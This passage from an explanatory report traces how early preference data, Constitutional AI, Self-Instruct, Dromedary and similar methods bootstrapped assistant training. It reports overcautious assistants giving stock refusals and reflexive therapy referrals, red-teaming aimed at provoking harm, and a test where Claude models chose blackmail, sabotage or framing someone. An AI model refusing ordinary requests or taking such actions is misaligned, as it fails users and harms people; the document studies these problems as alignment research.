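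With only 500 pairs from the final task, pre-training on all three sources clearly improved accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less.

The benefit of pre-training also depended on the training loss. When the reward model learned only to score the better text higher, pre-training usually did more harm than good once the final task had enough data. Adding a second loss, which trained the model to predict the words of the better text, made the benefit consistent. Askell and colleagues suspect that the first loss alone lets a model rely on superficial cues such as length.

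A less expected result was that pre-training worked better when the researchers converted each ranked pair into two yes-or-no judgments. If text A had beaten text B, the model learned to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good", without comparing A and B directly. On average across the final tasks, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with this binary pre-training than with ranked pre-training at 500 pairs, and 2 points higher at 5,000.

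The likely reason is that a detailed ranking from one website can conflict with the ranking wanted later, and the model has to unlearn it. To check this, Askell and colleagues gave 676 two-letter symbols a random ranking and pre-trained reward models on scrambled versions of it. They then fine-tuned each model on the original ranking. The more scrambled the ranking, the more pairs the model needed, and beyond a certain point it learned more slowly than a model with no pre-training. Pre-training only on whether each symbol was in the good half or the bad half worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled ranking. A developer who has not yet collected preference data cannot know how closely public votes match what labelers will prefer, so the binary form is the safer choice.

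The researchers also made pairs by keeping the better Reddit comment from each pair and replacing the other with one written by a language model. Pre-training on these pairs helped more than pre-training on pairs ranked by votes on the two final tasks that contain text written by models, and gave mixed results on the ethics questions. The supply of such pairs is almost unlimited, since any good piece of human writing can be paired with a model's attempt at the same subject.

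### Three rounds of comparisons

Anthropic used the distilled model to collect comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). When the project began, this 52-billion-parameter model was the only one available. Workers held conversations with it and chose between two replies at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Because the workers wrote the human side of each conversation, the same task supplied both the prompts and the comparisons, without customers or a separate prompt-writing stage.

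The workers did two kinds of task. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any task that can be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues trained a first reward model on the results and used it to improve the answers workers saw next.

| Round | Model writing the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
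|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Distilled model, with answers selected by the first reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

In the second round, the distilled model usually wrote 16 answers to each message, and the reward model selected among them. This rejection sampling improves the answers without further training the model that writes them. If a model gives a good answer one time in five, 16 independent answers will include at least one good one 97% of the time, though the reward model still has to select it. The third round lasted about five weeks. Roughly once a week, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies on all the data so far and gave workers the new versions.

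The falling accuracy in the last column suggests that the choice became harder as the answers improved. The later comparisons were still more useful. Bai and colleagues trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another with the same number drawn equally from all three rounds, and workers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three. The distilled model's unselected answers were therefore good enough to start the loop, but comparing more of them would have been a poor use of labelers' time.

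Even so, if the second round is included, the distilled model wrote the answers for about 81% of the helpfulness comparisons and for all of the red-teaming ones. It was also the first version of the policy. The fourteen conversations thus influenced most of the data used to train Anthropic's early assistants.

Reinforcement learning needed more prompts, so Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good questions from people and had it write more like them. The model produced 369,000 prompts, compared with 137,000 from the workers' conversations. Training on the generated prompts was about as efficient as training on the human ones.

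Workers collecting the red-teaming data always picked the more harmful reply, so conversations became increasingly harmful and the data contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. More data of this kind would not have fixed the problem. The reward model learned which replies to avoid but not how to respond well. Some early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help.

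### The workers' 63% agreement with researchers

Anthropic supervised its workers much less than OpenAI did. It began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that about 20 of them had produced 80% of the data. It selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, expecting that good writers would also be good judges. It did not test whether they agreed with the researchers, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

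Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons and found that researchers and workers agreed about 63% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with their summary labelers 77% of the time. The 63% figure, though close to chance, understates how good each judge is, because both make mistakes. Two people who each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time agree with each other only 62.5% of the time.

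If the workers' errors were mostly random, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of their choices could average out those errors. Consistent with this, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained only on the workers' choices. The researchers also suspected that the 320 comparisons were unusually hard, because the reward model's accuracy on them was several points below its average.

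Averaging does not remove errors that workers share. The workers seldom checked facts and often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on such choices, however many there are, learns to reward invented sources.

The workers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of performance on real tasks.

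### Why Anthropic dropped distillation

Anthropic soon stopped using context distillation. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that they trained their new policies directly from pretrained base models. They had seen little benefit from context distillation because reinforcement learning improved the models much more. They add that their base models had also improved since the earlier work.

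This suggests that a policy can start reinforcement learning as a plain base model and end up about as good, at least when a reward model trained on many comparisons is already available. The paper includes no side-by-side test, so the size of the difference is unknown, and the improved base models may account for part of it.

The training settings help explain why the starting model mattered so little. Anthropic's KL penalty had a strength of only 0.001, and the divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100. The penalty therefore subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, on a scale where a difference of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With such a weak penalty, a policy can move far from a poor starting model if it sometimes writes an answer worth rewarding.

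However, by December 2022 Anthropic already had 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, the first of which it had collected by showing workers a distilled model's answers. Anthropic did not test whether it could have collected useful comparisons from those workers with a plain base model. Its researchers had earlier kept unprompted models out of the head-to-head tests, which suggests that they doubted it. Distillation, or at least the prompt behind it, may have been unnecessary for training the policy but necessary for obtaining the data.

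### In-context examples with later base models

Base models have improved since 2021 and now need fewer examples to behave like an assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a prompt called URIAL, made up of general instructions and three questions with answers. It is 1,011 tokens long, compared with nearly 7,000 for Anthropic's conversations.

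Lin and colleagues first measured how much later training changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among the top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were stylistic, such as polite openings, transitions and warnings.

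This measurement makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had begun. The largest differences came in the first few tokens. Without the chat model's opening, the base model might have asked another question and never reached the point where the two agree. Example answers can help it get past those first tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-4 graded most of the answers from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the rest, which were about safety. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.47. Mistral's base model, which is the same size but stronger, averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44.

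URIAL is less independent of earlier preference training than Anthropic's prompt was. Lin and colleagues modeled the style of their three answers on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and adapted the instructions from Llama 2's chat version, all of which had already been through preference training. The prompt therefore carries over a style that other companies' labelers helped select, and a judge model from OpenAI may well favor that style.

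*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports less favorable results on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer | Answer to follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama 2 70B, official chat version | 7.37 | 7.03 |
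| Llama 3 70B base with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Llama 3 70B, official chat version | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The official version scored higher on average in every pair that Zhao and colleagues tested. URIAL was weakest on follow-ups, probably because its three examples contain none. Extending the examples to two turns raised the follow-up score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model from 5.31 to 6.44.

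Part of URIAL's success also came from Lin and colleagues always taking the model's most likely token and penalizing repetition. With those settings, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. A developer who needs a first policy can therefore get some of the benefit just by changing how tokens are chosen. But always taking the most likely token gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, so collecting two different answers to compare requires some randomness or a second model.

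Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. In the first turn of a conversation, the two methods were about equal for Mistral up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match it. Fine-tuning always did better on follow-up questions. Prompting is therefore a reasonable way to get initial answers for comparison when only a few dozen written examples are available, especially in single-turn conversations.

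Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, asked whether such a prompt can replace fine-tuning for smaller models and in languages other than English. On the same 5-point scale that Lin and colleagues used, base models of 8 and 9 billion parameters scored 4.06 in English with URIAL, and their fine-tuned versions scored 4.45. Models of 1 to 2 billion parameters scored 2.83 with URIAL and 3.74 with fine-tuning. The gap was also wider in French and Spanish, where written demonstrations are harder to find, than in English.

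Their results differ sharply between two families of models. URIAL scored 4.27 and the fine-tuned version 4.29 for the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, while the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were 3.85 and 4.62. Ponce and Etchegoyhen note that Llama's official version had been through preference training and EuroLLM's had not. If that explains the difference, a few examples can nearly replace SFT in a good base model but cannot replace the preference comparisons that follow. This is only suggestive, because the two families also differ in their training data.

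In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) returned to Anthropic's distinction between conditioning on examples and training on them. They found that the two methods produce different patterns of activity inside a model, even when both adapt it to the same task. They then trained models to reproduce the internal activity that examples in the prompt cause, whereas context distillation had copied only the output probabilities. Doing this before SFT made the models more accurate on 12 benchmarks and their confidence more reliable, so the examples helped prepare models for SFT even where they could not replace it.

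## Constitutional AI: written principles in place of the first harmlessness labels

Anthropic's first assistant often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", because the workers' red-teaming choices had rewarded evasive replies. Correcting this with human labels would have required tens of thousands of new ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues tried to get both the demonstrations and the comparisons for harmlessness from models guided by a short list of written principles, with no human labels of harm. They called the list a constitution, partly because every developer has to choose principles for an AI system, even if those principles are never stated.

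The researchers first checked whether models could recognize the better of two answers. They wrote 217 difficult comparisons, most of them about subtle harms, and added them to 221 older ones. Base models answered these as multiple-choice questions. Larger models did better, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

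### Critique and revision

The procedure starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only for helpfulness, using human comparisons, so it was willing to help with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a prewritten request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The same model writes a critique saying that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second prewritten request asks for a new version without the harmful content, and the model responds by advising strongly against hacking and mentioning possible legal trouble.

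Finally, the researchers drop the first answer and the critique and pair the revision with the user's question. The result is a demonstration like those OpenAI's labelers had written by hand.

Each principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs. Many are nearly identical, while others target particular problems such as sexism, crime or unsuitability for children. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. Using more principles did not improve the revisions' harmlessness scores, but it seemed to make the revisions more varied.

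The first revision usually removed most of the harm. In another example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision replaces the shoplifting tips with a suggestion to try food banks. The model writes in its second critique that this answer is perfect, and in its fourth that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Large models revised about as well without them, but smaller models revised better when they wrote a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the step for all sizes because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

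### Why the revisions come before reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on the helpful assistant's ordinary answers to harmless requests. They call this model SL-CAI, for supervised learning with Constitutional AI.

This stage comes first because a policy that nearly always names a hacking app produces few thoughtful refusals for the reward model to score highly. Training on revisions makes such refusals common from the start, so reinforcement learning needs less exploration and can be shorter. SL-CAI also generates the answers for the comparisons, so they are on-distribution when reinforcement learning begins.

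People who tested the models found SL-CAI more harmless than the helpful assistant but less harmless than an assistant trained on human harm labels, so the revisions alone were not enough. They also found it less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues do not report a run that used AI labels but skipped this stage, so the paper does not show how much the stage reduced the searching needed during reinforcement learning.

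### Soft and clamped labels

For the comparisons, SL-CAI generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, normally a base model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them. A few worked examples come before this text, which ends with "The answer is:" so that a model that can only continue text can still give a judgment. This stage also has 16 principles, again drawn at random. One is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

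The feedback model's label is a probability. Suppose it gives 0.30 to A as the next token, 0.10 to B and the rest to other tokens. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. With d as A's score minus B's, the reward model's loss on this pair is

−0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.75, a score difference of about 1.1. A hard label would put all the weight on the first term, and the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the answers it rated 75% likely to be better were in fact better.

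In a second version, the helpful assistant replaced the base model as judge and reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually included an explicit verdict, which pushed the probability of each response close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore replaced any probability above 60% with 60% and any below 40% with 40%.

| Label for the preferred answer | Score difference the reward model aims for |
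|---|---|
| 99% (unclamped) | 4.6 |
| 80% (clamped to 20–80%) | 1.4 |
| 60% (clamped to 40–60%) | 0.4 |

Clamping preserves the judge's choice but discards most of its confidence. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them more. Without clamping, policies learned to give more extreme responses.

### Crowdworkers' ratings and over-training

Crowdworkers made 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons among 24 versions of the models in open-ended conversations. Bai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, chess-style ratings in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The policies trained on AI labels scored as more harmless than the helpful assistant, the assistant trained on human harm labels, and SL-CAI. Having the judge reason step by step made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less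 helpful.

The comparison with human labels was uneven. Workers in the new tests were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older human labels had favored evasion. The policies trained on AI labels also started from SL-CAI, while those trained on human labels started from plain base models, so some of the advantage could come from the revisions instead of the AI labels.

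The assistant trained on human harm labels also became steadily less harmful during training, as measured by a separate automatic harmfulness score for answers to 64 selected prompts. Human labels could therefore reduce harm, but the ones Anthropic had collected also taught the assistant to be evasive.

Policies trained too much on the AI labels became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Rewriting a principle was far quicker than collecting new labels, but someone still had to read the answers and notice the problem.

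### How much the method depends on earlier human feedback

The two stages used the following material. The totals for model-written answers follow from the number of prompts and samples.

| Material | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | People |
| More prompts of the same kind | 140,335 | A base model shown examples |
| Revised answers | About 731,000 | The helpful assistant |
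| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | People |
| Answers to the helpfulness prompts | About 271,000 | The helpful assistant |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 | A base model, or the helpful assistant when reasoning |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | People |

The helpful assistant generated every answer used in the supervised stage, and it could not have been trained without human comparisons. Human comparisons of helpfulness also made up about 43% of the final reward model's data. Constitutional AI thus replaced human labels for harmlessness but still relied on them for helpfulness.

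In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues object that self-critique "necessitates RLHF warm-up". They train their assistant, Dromedary, on answers that a base model writes with principles in its prompt. Bai and colleagues had described their own starting point more broadly as "any model trained to follow instructions". They also expected that a base model with extensive prompting could learn to be helpful without human feedback, but they did not try it.

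The objection accurately describes what Anthropic did, but it is too strong as a general rule. Critique and revision require a model that can follow two unusual instructions in a row. Supervised fine-tuning might be enough to teach that, though the developer would still need a source of demonstrations.

People also contributed some judgments about harm. The helpful assistant sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers gave it five handwritten examples of the whole sequence. Four concern harmful or hostile conversations, including one about burning down a house for the insurance. In two, the critique approves the original answer and the revision leaves it unchanged. These examples are a very small set of human harmlessness demonstrations. The researchers also measured whether the revisions were improving with reward models trained on human harm labels, but they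 did not use those labels to train the new policies.

### Small open models

Outside Anthropic, researchers have mostly begun with models that already follow instructions. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, which contains instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The model then critiqued and revised its answers to Anthropic's harmful prompts, producing 10,000 training conversations. For the second stage, GPT-4o chose one answer from each pair, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

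The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because answers to follow-up questions got worse. The final model sometimes repeated its closing pleasantries over and over. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that small models may struggle to improve themselves. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because filtering out the emojis might have fixed the problem and Zhang did not test a larger model.

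This replication shows that the model being trained need not have had preference training. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had been through such training, supplied the first demonstrations and the comparisons, so the replication does not show that the method can work without any preference training.

The ability to critique also varies between models of similar size. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that self-critique reduced harm most consistently in models based on Llama. The other models could recognize harm when tested directly, but applied that knowledge less reliably in open-ended critiques. If this holds more widely, a weak starting model may be able to label comparisons before it can write good revisions.

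A constitution can also be used to produce comparisons without a judge. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, about ten first-person statements describing a personality and had it answer prompts in character. The student model answered the same prompts without the statements. The researchers then trained the student with DPO, always treating the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's as rejected. The students were instruction-tuned releases of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so both answers in every pair came from models that had already learned to act as assistants.

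### Learning principles from a base model's own answers

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a true cold start. Its method, SAMI, trains a base model to follow principles without demonstrations, preference labels or critiques. Another model writes the principles and their opposites, and the base model answers each request under several combinations of them. Training then makes each answer more likely under the combination that produced it than under the other combinations.

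For example, suppose an answer written under "be concise" is e (about 2.7) times as likely under that principle as under its opposite. Someone who saw only the answer, and considered both principles equally likely beforehand, could be 73% confident that it was written under "be concise". SAMI is meant to increase that confidence by raising a lower bound on I(Y; C | X), the mutual information between answers Y and constitutions C given the requests X. This works only if the base model already answers slightly differently under different principles.

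After three rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to its base model 66% of the time on helpfulness requests and 77% on harmlessness requests. It also slightly preferred the trained model to Mistral's official instruction-tuned version. Claude Opus, an Anthropic assistant, wrote the principles for this test. The principles need not come from a strong assistant, because those written by the small instruction-tuned Mistral also improved the larger Mixtral base model's summaries. People could presumably write them too.

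GPT-4 judged how well the answers followed the principles, which may differ from how good the answers were. Govande (2024), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, found that a SAMI model beat a supervised one 58% of the time when the judge had the principles, but only about half the time when it did not. Govande had first tried to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own base-model answers, but they gave too little signal, so the experiment used answers from the instruction-tuned version instead.

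### Training data from Anthropic's later constitution

Anthropic now has a much longer constitution and uses it for more kinds of data. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has more than 80 pages on the values that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, is meant to have and the reasons for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses for training future versions, so the constitution can help supply prompts, demonstrations and comparisons. Several Claude models also wrote first drafts of parts of it.

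*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later form of critique and revision. Claude writes conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude then answers the user, having been given extra instructions that encourage it to follow the constitution. Another copy of Claude reads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section better.

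The researchers tested the resulting models in fictional situations that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time before the training, and about 1% of the time after training on 3 million tokens of the advice conversations. Without the final rewriting step, the rate after training was 19%, so most of the benefit in this dataset came from the rewriting.

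Anthropic also uses the constitution before training on the first demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic blog posts, papers and other documents about the constitution, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, before training them on ordinary chats. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of this early training lasted through reinforcement learning.

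Claude wrote most of these documents, so a developer without an existing assistant could not copy the whole procedure. In an experiment closer to what such a developer could do, a base model wrote 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution. Its prompt contained the constitution and the opening of a document that called for a story. Training on these stories before the chats also made harmful actions significantly less common.

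## Self-Instruct and Dromedary: a base model writes its own demonstrations

In Constitutional AI, an assistant that Anthropic had already trained on human comparisons wrote the demonstrations. In the same month, December 2022, academic researchers Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed in *SELF-INSTRUCT* that a base model could do similar work. They had GPT-3 write the prompts and the answers, then fine-tuned the same model on them. People wrote only 175 tasks, compared with the 12,725 demonstrations behind InstructGPT. These tasks were the seed data, a small human-written set from which a method produces a larger one.

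### One task through the pipeline

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each consisting of an instruction and one worked example. Twenty-five are classification tasks, which have a short list of possible answers.

To get new instructions, the program draws eight from the pool, six written by people and two written earlier by the model. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues this as it would any numbered list. The program cuts it off before task 16, so one request yields up to seven new instructions. Suppose task 9 is "Decide whether a recipe is suitable for a vegetarian".

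The program next shows GPT-3 a list of 31 instructions, each marked as classification or not, and asks whether the new instruction is a classification task. The recipe task has two possible answers, so GPT-3 should mark it as classification.

The result determines the order in which GPT-3 writes an example. If the task isn't classification, such as writing an email to turn down a job offer, GPT-3 writes any input the task needs and then the output. This order worked badly for classification because the inputs mostly fitted one label. When asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct ones. For classification tasks, it instead writes each possible label first and then an input to match. In the recipe task, it might write "Suitable" followed by a recipe for lentil soup, and "Not suitable" followed by one for bacon pancakes.

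In the last step, filtering, the program compares the new instruction with every instruction in the pool using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the pool contains "Tell me whether a film is suitable for children". This instruction and the new one both have nine words and share "whether", "a", "is", "suitable" and "for", so the score is 5/9, or 0.56. The program accepts scores below 0.7, so the recipe task joins the pool. If the pool had contained "Decide whether a recipe is suitable for a beginner", the score would have been 0.89, and the program would have rejected the new task even though the two tasks differ. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that repeat the input, and examples that give one input two different outputs.

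In training, the instruction and the recipe form the prompt, and the model learns to produce the label as its answer. The researchers varied the layout, sometimes leaving out words such as "Input:", so that the model would not depend on one format.

GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples in this way. Generating them through OpenAI's API cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost another $338.

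### What noisy demonstrations teach

One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. Only 54% met all three criteria. If the sample is representative, about 38,000 of the 82,439 demonstrations contain some error.

Training GPT-3 on the demonstrations it wrote still improved it greatly. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on 119 language-processing tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection, and scored its answers by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers.

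| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's public datasets | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own demonstrations | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the collection's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own demonstrations and those training tasks | 51.6 |

The score of 6.8 is a poor measure of GPT-3's knowledge. GPT-3 tended to write irrelevant or repetitive text without stopping, and the test had no stop marker to cut it off. T5-LM, a base model with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7. Much of GPT-3's improvement therefore probably came from learning to give a short answer and stop.

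InstructGPT-001 is text-davinci-001, the customer version, which OpenAI trained by imitation. Self-Instruct thus came close to supervised training on human data, but the comparison does not show how it would perform against reinforcement learning.

A demonstration with a wrong answer can still teach the right form. Suppose GPT-3 had written a risotto with chicken stock under "Suitable". The label is false, but the example shows that this kind of request is answered with one of two labels and nothing more. Training reinforces the basic pattern of request and answer more consistently than any particular mistake, because all the demonstrations share the pattern while their mistakes vary. Wang and colleagues observed that most of the flawed examples were at least partly correct or in the right format.

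The effect of dataset size supports this explanation. Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions stopped rising after a few hundred instructions. The researchers also wrote 252 requests that were more practical, such as drafting emails and programs, and rated the answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. These ratings improved until about 16,000 instructions and then nearly leveled off. When trained on the full dataset, the model gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001.

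The errors did hurt performance. When the stronger InstructGPT-003 rewrote all the outputs, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new versions did 10% better. This setup uses InstructGPT-003 as a teacher model, an approach that Stanford's Alpaca later took.

The audit also suggests that GPT-3 could have written pairs of answers useful for comparison. With worked examples in its prompt, it wrote acceptable outputs 58% of the time. By the earlier formula, about 49% of pairs would contain exactly one acceptable answer. Customers' requests would probably have been harder, because GPT-3 chose these tasks itself and its outputs averaged only 19 words. Wang and colleagues collected no comparisons, but they suggested training a reward model to select better outputs.

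### Dromedary's principles and internal thoughts

Self-Instruct gave GPT-3 examples of tasks but no general guidance on what makes an answer good or when to refuse. Sun and colleagues added this guidance in Dromedary, which they built from Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA-65b. By their count, the human contribution was fewer than 300 lines: 195 seed prompts (175 of them from Self-Instruct), 16 principles and 5 worked examples.

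The method has four stages:

1. LLaMA writes the prompts. Self-Instruct produced 267,597. The researchers also described 20 types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those that require legal expertise or knowledge of future events. LLaMA suggested topics for each type and wrote another 99,121 prompts about them.
2. LLaMA answers the prompts with the principles and worked examples in front of it. After filtering, 258,878 prompts with answers remained.
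3. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA on these prompts and answers without the principles or examples. They call this "principle engraving".
4. They instruct the resulting model to answer at length, and fine-tune LLaMA on 358,777 of its longer answers. They call this "verbose cloning".

In the second stage, a short note called "internal thoughts" comes before each answer. In one worked example, the user asks who the US president is in 2025. The handwritten note states that the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021 and lists the principles that apply, including candor and dated knowledge. The assistant then names the president as of 2021 and advises the user to check a current source. When a new prompt follows the five examples, LLaMA continues the pattern by writing a note and a matching answer. The model thus selects the relevant principles itself, whereas Constitutional AI drew them at random.

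The third stage removes the notes as well as the principles. It serves the same purpose as Anthropic's context distillation, but the model imitates written answers instead of matching probabilities. The fine-tuned model did better than LLaMA did when given the full prompt.

However, its answers were often too short, and some were encyclopedia-like passages that didn't address the question. The prompt may have been partly responsible. LLaMA's context window held 2,048 tokens, and the principles and examples took up about 1,800 of them, so the researchers capped its answers at 256 tokens. They later switched to Llama 2, which has a context window twice as long, and improved the worked examples. The new model performed better even without the fourth stage.

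| Test | LLaMA-65b | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers to questions that invite common errors | 57% | 74% | 72% |
| Answers both truthful and informative | 53% | 57% | 61% |
| Choosing the better of two answers, overall | 77% | 85% | 83% |
| Choosing the more harmless of two answers | 71% | 91% | 91% |

The model's longer answers were more informative, but it became slightly worse at choosing between answers, which Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". The last two rows, which use Anthropic's set of about 200 handwritten comparisons, suggest that a model trained on its own answers could also label some of the first comparisons, particularly for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary beat Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations.

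Dromedary was less independent of existing assistants than the count of 300 lines suggests. The count leaves out 910 training pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that help the model identify itself. Sun and colleagues also drew on Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot when writing the principles. The handwritten answer about the president begins "As an AI language model, my knowledge extends only until September 2021", which closely resembles ChatGPT's stock disclaimer of the time. Several of Dromedary's published answers to sensitive questions also begin with "As an AI language model".

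### Web pages as ready-made answers

In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was much better at inventing instructions than at carrying them out. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used passages that people had already written on the web as the answers, and had a model write only the instruction for each.

The seed data were 3,200 prompts with answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA to produce the answer from the instruction and another to produce the instruction from the answer. The second copy then wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 web passages. Given a passage about storing bread, it might write "How do I keep bread from going stale?" The first copy rated each pair on a 5-point scale, and the researchers kept only the top-rated pairs. They trained a new model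 on those pairs and the seeds, had it rate all the pairs again, and trained the final model, Humpback, on the new selection of 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

Without the filtering, adding more web passages did not improve the model. The selected pairs alone were no better than the same number of seed examples, but combining them with the seeds worked much better than using the seeds alone. The seeds show how an assistant answers, and the web passages cover a wider range of subjects.

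With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter Humpback beat text-davinci-003 84% of the time. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, beat it 72% of the time. Turning web pages into demonstrations therefore helped more than nearly tripling the number of human-written ones. A version of Humpback built on Llama 2 70B won 88% of the time, and Llama 2-Chat, trained with 1.4 million human annotations, won 93%.

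Humpback did depend on human comparisons to select the demonstrations for its seed models, though no model had learned from the comparisons themselves. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked the answers to each prompt, and Li and colleagues used only those ranked best.

### The limits of a model's own knowledge

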